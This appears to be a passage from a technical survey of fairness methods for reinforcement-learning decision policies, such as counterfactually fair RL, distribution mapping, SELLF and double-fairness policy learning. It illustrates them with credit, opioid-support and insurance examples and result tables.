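A second line of research aims at a version of equal decisions. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness from one decision to many. At every step, a person's chance of each decision must be the same as if she had belonged to the other group but had the same past decisions and background terms.

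A policy that doesn't use group membership can still fail the criterion, because a person's state can carry the same information. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, although they are more sensitive to pain. A program that uses only reported pain may therefore give them too little time with a counsellor.

The algorithm estimates the state each person would have had in every group, and gives the policy only the combined record. Suppose first-year credit scores average 600 in group z0 and 660 in group z1, and a loan raises the expected score by 20 points in z0 and 30 in z1. A woman in z0 starts at 620, gets a loan and finishes the year at 650.

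1. In the first year, she is 20 points above her group's average. As a member of z1, she would have had 660 + 20 = 680, so her record is (620, 680).
2. After the loan, the model predicts 620 + 20 = 640 for her. She actually has 650, so her background term is +10.
3. As a member of z1 with the same loan and the same background term, she would have 680 + 30 + 10 = 720. Her new record is (650, 720).

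A member of z1 who starts at 680, gets a loan and finishes at 720 has the same two records. A policy based only on these records must treat the two people alike.

The algorithm also replaces each reward with an average of the rewards the person would have received in each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. This helps the policy reach the highest return that fairness allows, though fairness doesn't require it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the environment's rules don't change, the best policy of this kind depends only on the latest combined record. A bank can therefore use the rewritten data with existing methods such as fitted Q iteration, which estimates the long-run value of each decision from past records.

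Once in use, the policy must store each year's estimate, because the next year's estimate starts from it. Errors can therefore build up. If the model overstates the yearly growth of z1's scores by 3 points, the estimate for a member of z0 could be 30 points too high after ten years.

### Matching ranks instead of adding differences

The calculation above assumes additive noise, meaning that the background term adds the same number of points whichever group the person is in. This is the uniform shift that Nilforoshan and colleagues think is rare.

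Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 40 points in z0 and 20 in z1, and the averages are still 600 and 660. An applicant in z0 with a score of 640 is above about 84% of her group. The additive method estimates that she would score 700 in z1, which would raise her relative standing to above about 98% of that group.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* matches ranks instead. It assigns her a score of 680, which is higher than the scores of 84% of z1. In later years, it ranks her among people who had the same previous state and decision, then finds the value at that rank among members of z1 who had her estimated z1 state and the same decision.

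This requires only that a higher background term always means a higher score, and additive noise is a special case. The assumption would fail if a trait such as willingness to move house raised scores in z1 but lowered them in z0, because a person's rank would then differ between the two. The method also assumes a single background term for each part of the state, and it takes more computing than the additive method.

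In simulations where the noise wasn't additive, distribution mapping made fairer decisions than every alternative except choosing at random. The additive method was less fair and earned a lower return, and its results varied a lot between runs. When the noise was additive, the two methods were comparable.

### How much fairness the methods achieve

Both papers measure unfairness by the share of decisions that would change if the person's group changed, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PyCFRL*, present a free Python library that runs the additive method and estimates this measure for any policy. Their example uses synthetic records of 500 people over ten steps:

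| Policy | Return | Share of decisions that would change |
|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | −1.444 | 0 |
| Uses membership and state | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| Uses state only | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Uses the combined record | 7.358 | 0.042 |

Leaving membership out made the decisions slightly less fair here. Using the combined record removed about 90% of the unfairness and reduced the return by about 15%. The library can't yet handle non-additive noise or records of different lengths.

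The real data come from PowerED, a trial of support for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, a program gave each of 207 patients a short automated call, a longer recorded one or 20 minutes with a counsellor. Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained with membership gave more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, male or non-Hispanic. The table shows the unfairness that each paper measured on these data:

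| Attribute | Membership left out (2026) | Additive method (2025) | Additive method (2026) | Distribution mapping (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Sex | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Distribution mapping did better than the additive method for education and ethnicity, and slightly worse for sex, where leaving group membership out worked best. But the measure is unreliable. The additive method's score for education more than doubled between the two papers, although the patients were the same. Nobody can observe which call a patient would have received as a member of another group, so each paper estimated it with its own model. The 2026 figures rely on distribution mapping's own estimates, which may bias the comparison in that method's favor.

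Fairness also seems to have reduced the return only slightly in this trial. In the 2025 results, the fair policy's return was within about 0.5% of the return of the policy that used membership. But random decisions came within about 1.2%, so the choice of call seems to have made little difference to the recorded outcome. Fairness could reduce the return more where the decisions matter more.

### What this removes and what it leaves

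Counterfactual fairness stops the bank from treating people differently because of their group, and from acting on the part of a state that comes from inherited differences or an unfair environment. It constrains only the bank's decisions, and the inherited differences and unfair environment still affect outcomes.

In the toy bank, z0 is at level 2 and z1 is at level 3, so both groups have the combined record (2, 3) and get the same credit. The returns are therefore the same as under equal decisions, and z0 is behind in both the fair and the unfair environment.

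Counterfactual fairness even rules out some policies that would help. The earlier rule that gave extra credit to anyone below level 3 closed an inherited gap without using group membership. It violates counterfactual fairness because a member of z0 gets the extra credit only as a result of her group's lower level.

The effects of the bank's past decisions also remain. If the bank refused someone last year because she belonged to z0, the algorithm estimates the score she would have as a member of z1 whom the bank had also refused. Both her actual score and the estimated one therefore include the damage from the refusal. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter definition that would correct for past decisions, but it would lower the achievable return further.

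A lender would also have a legal problem. The policy treats a z0 applicant with 620 like a z1 applicant with 680, so it may approve a z0 applicant with 620 and refuse a z1 applicant with 620. In the previous section's terms, this is a lower cutoff for z0, even though group membership is not a direct input to the policy.

### Outcomes the bank never sees

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a lender can look perfectly fair among the people it approved and still be unfair overall. Equal opportunity is the extreme case because the approval rate among approved applicants is always 100%, so the measured gap between groups is always zero.

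The bank can instead predict how the refused applicants would have done, but then errors in the predictions distort the gap. For the share of each group that would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues derive:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the bank refuses, and ε is the amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those refused. Suppose 70% of z1 and 60% of z0 would repay. The bank refuses 20% of z1 and 60% of z0, and the model overestimates repayment among those refused by 10 percentage points for z1 and 20 for z0. The error in the estimated gap is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.10, which cancels the true gap of 0.10.

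A program trained to reduce the measured gap could learn to exploit such errors. To prevent this, Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, splits the tolerance equally between the measured gap and a cautious estimate of its error. If the true gap may be at most 5 points, each must stay below 2.5. SELLF estimates the error from approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused ones. It also rewards the lender for approving some uncertain applicants, because without them SELLF would have nobody to compare with the people the lender refused.

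In a simulation based on real credit scores, these were the gaps in approval rates among people who would repay:

| Program | True gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which pursues only profit | 0.38 | 625 |
| Three programs with fairness or other constraints | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
| A fair program that sees everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

(The paper's totals include a starting balance of 1,000, which the table leaves out.) The three constrained programs measured fairness only among approved applicants, so their measurements showed no gap to correct. SELLF nearly eliminated the gap but reduced profit by about 60%.

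SELLF was less successful in a simulation of Brazilian school admissions, where the aim was to equalise the share of students able to pass an exam. The gap was 0.12 with SELLF and 0.15 with PPO, and no program got below the target of 0.05. The students' starting points and the rules of the simulation mattered more than who got a place. SELLF learned from 500,000 simulated decisions, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning on real people may be unacceptable when the stakes are high. They leave a version that learns from existing records to future work.

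### Fair decisions and fair outcomes together

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for policies that treat similar people in the two groups alike and also give them equal outcomes. The method covers a single round of decisions. Unlike InsightFair, it separates the benefit the decision-maker wants to maximise from the benefit that has to be fair, so a bank could maximise profit while equalising the borrowers' welfare.

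The paper proves exactly when a policy can be fair in both ways. Among people with the same recorded features, let d₁ be z1's advantage over z0 if both get a loan, and d₀ its advantage if neither does. A bank that lends to the same share p of each group leaves an average gap of p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀. A value of p from 0 to 1 makes this gap zero if and only if d₁ and d₀ have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero.

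If z1 does better than z0 by 1 with a loan and worse by 0.5 without one, the bank can close the gap by lending to a third of each group. If a loan is worth more to z1 and the groups do equally well without one, the only solution is to lend to nobody, as in an earlier example. In the unfair toy environment, z0 is one point behind z1 whatever the bank does, so no policy is fair in both ways.

When there is no such policy, Bian and colleagues first find the policies for which neither kind of unfairness can go down without the other going up. They then choose the one that is best for the decision-maker. They applied the method to 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records, where the decision was whether to label a customer high-risk and the groups were men and women:

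| Policy | Value to the insurer | Unfairness of decisions | Unfairness of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Fair decisions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The joint policy removed most of both kinds of unfairness, and its value to the insurer was about 8% lower than that of the highest-value policy. The records contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them and adjusted them for gender, among other things. These outcomes therefore aren't evidence about real customers.

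The second application, admission of 335 students to an entrepreneurship programme, shows that the method can sacrifice fairness that it is supposed to put first. The joint policy scored 0.09 for unfair decisions and 0.06 for unfair outcomes, worse on both measures than the policy that aimed only at fair decisions, which scored 0.00 and 0.02. The joint policy did lead to more entrepreneurial activity (0.22 compared with 0.15). The likely reason is that the method accepts policies within a tolerance of the fairest ones, and the tolerance is large when there are so few records. By the researchers' formula, it is about 0.26 for 335 people, much larger than any of these unfairness scores.

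### Choosing a method and watching the results

| Criterion | Suitable method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal decisions for people in the same state | A policy that ignores membership | Existing gaps may persist |
| Equal decisions for people whose states would match if their group were the same | The additive method or distribution mapping | Relies on states that nobody can observe, and uses membership to estimate them |
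| Equal opportunity, when the bank sees only approved applicants' outcomes | SELLF | Has to approve some uncertain applicants |
| Equal states | Fair-S, or Hu and colleagues' method | May make the advantaged group worse off or require group-specific decisions |
| Equal returns | InsightFair, with both faults corrected | Needs an accurate model and permission to use membership |
| Equal decisions and outcomes in one round | Bian and colleagues' method | An exact solution may not exist |

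After deployment, the bank should keep track of several things for each group:

- **Rewards, states and decisions.** The bank should record which group is ahead as well as the size of the gap, because a compensatory policy can overshoot.
- **Errors in predicting the next state.** If the model becomes consistently too optimistic about one group, the environment may have changed. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically for this reason.
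- **Refusal rates and errors in predicting repayment.** A group with many refusals and poor predictions could have a large hidden gap. The bank can check by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, where the law allows.
- **The test for dynamics fairness.** If the environment becomes fair, compensation for its effects is no longer justified.

A policy with separate thresholds can leave no comparable records, which makes that last check impossible, as in the earlier example of a bank with two cutoffs. InsightFair has the same problem because it repeats the fairness test on data that its separate plans helped produce. Before using such a policy, the bank should decide how to keep collecting comparable records from both groups.
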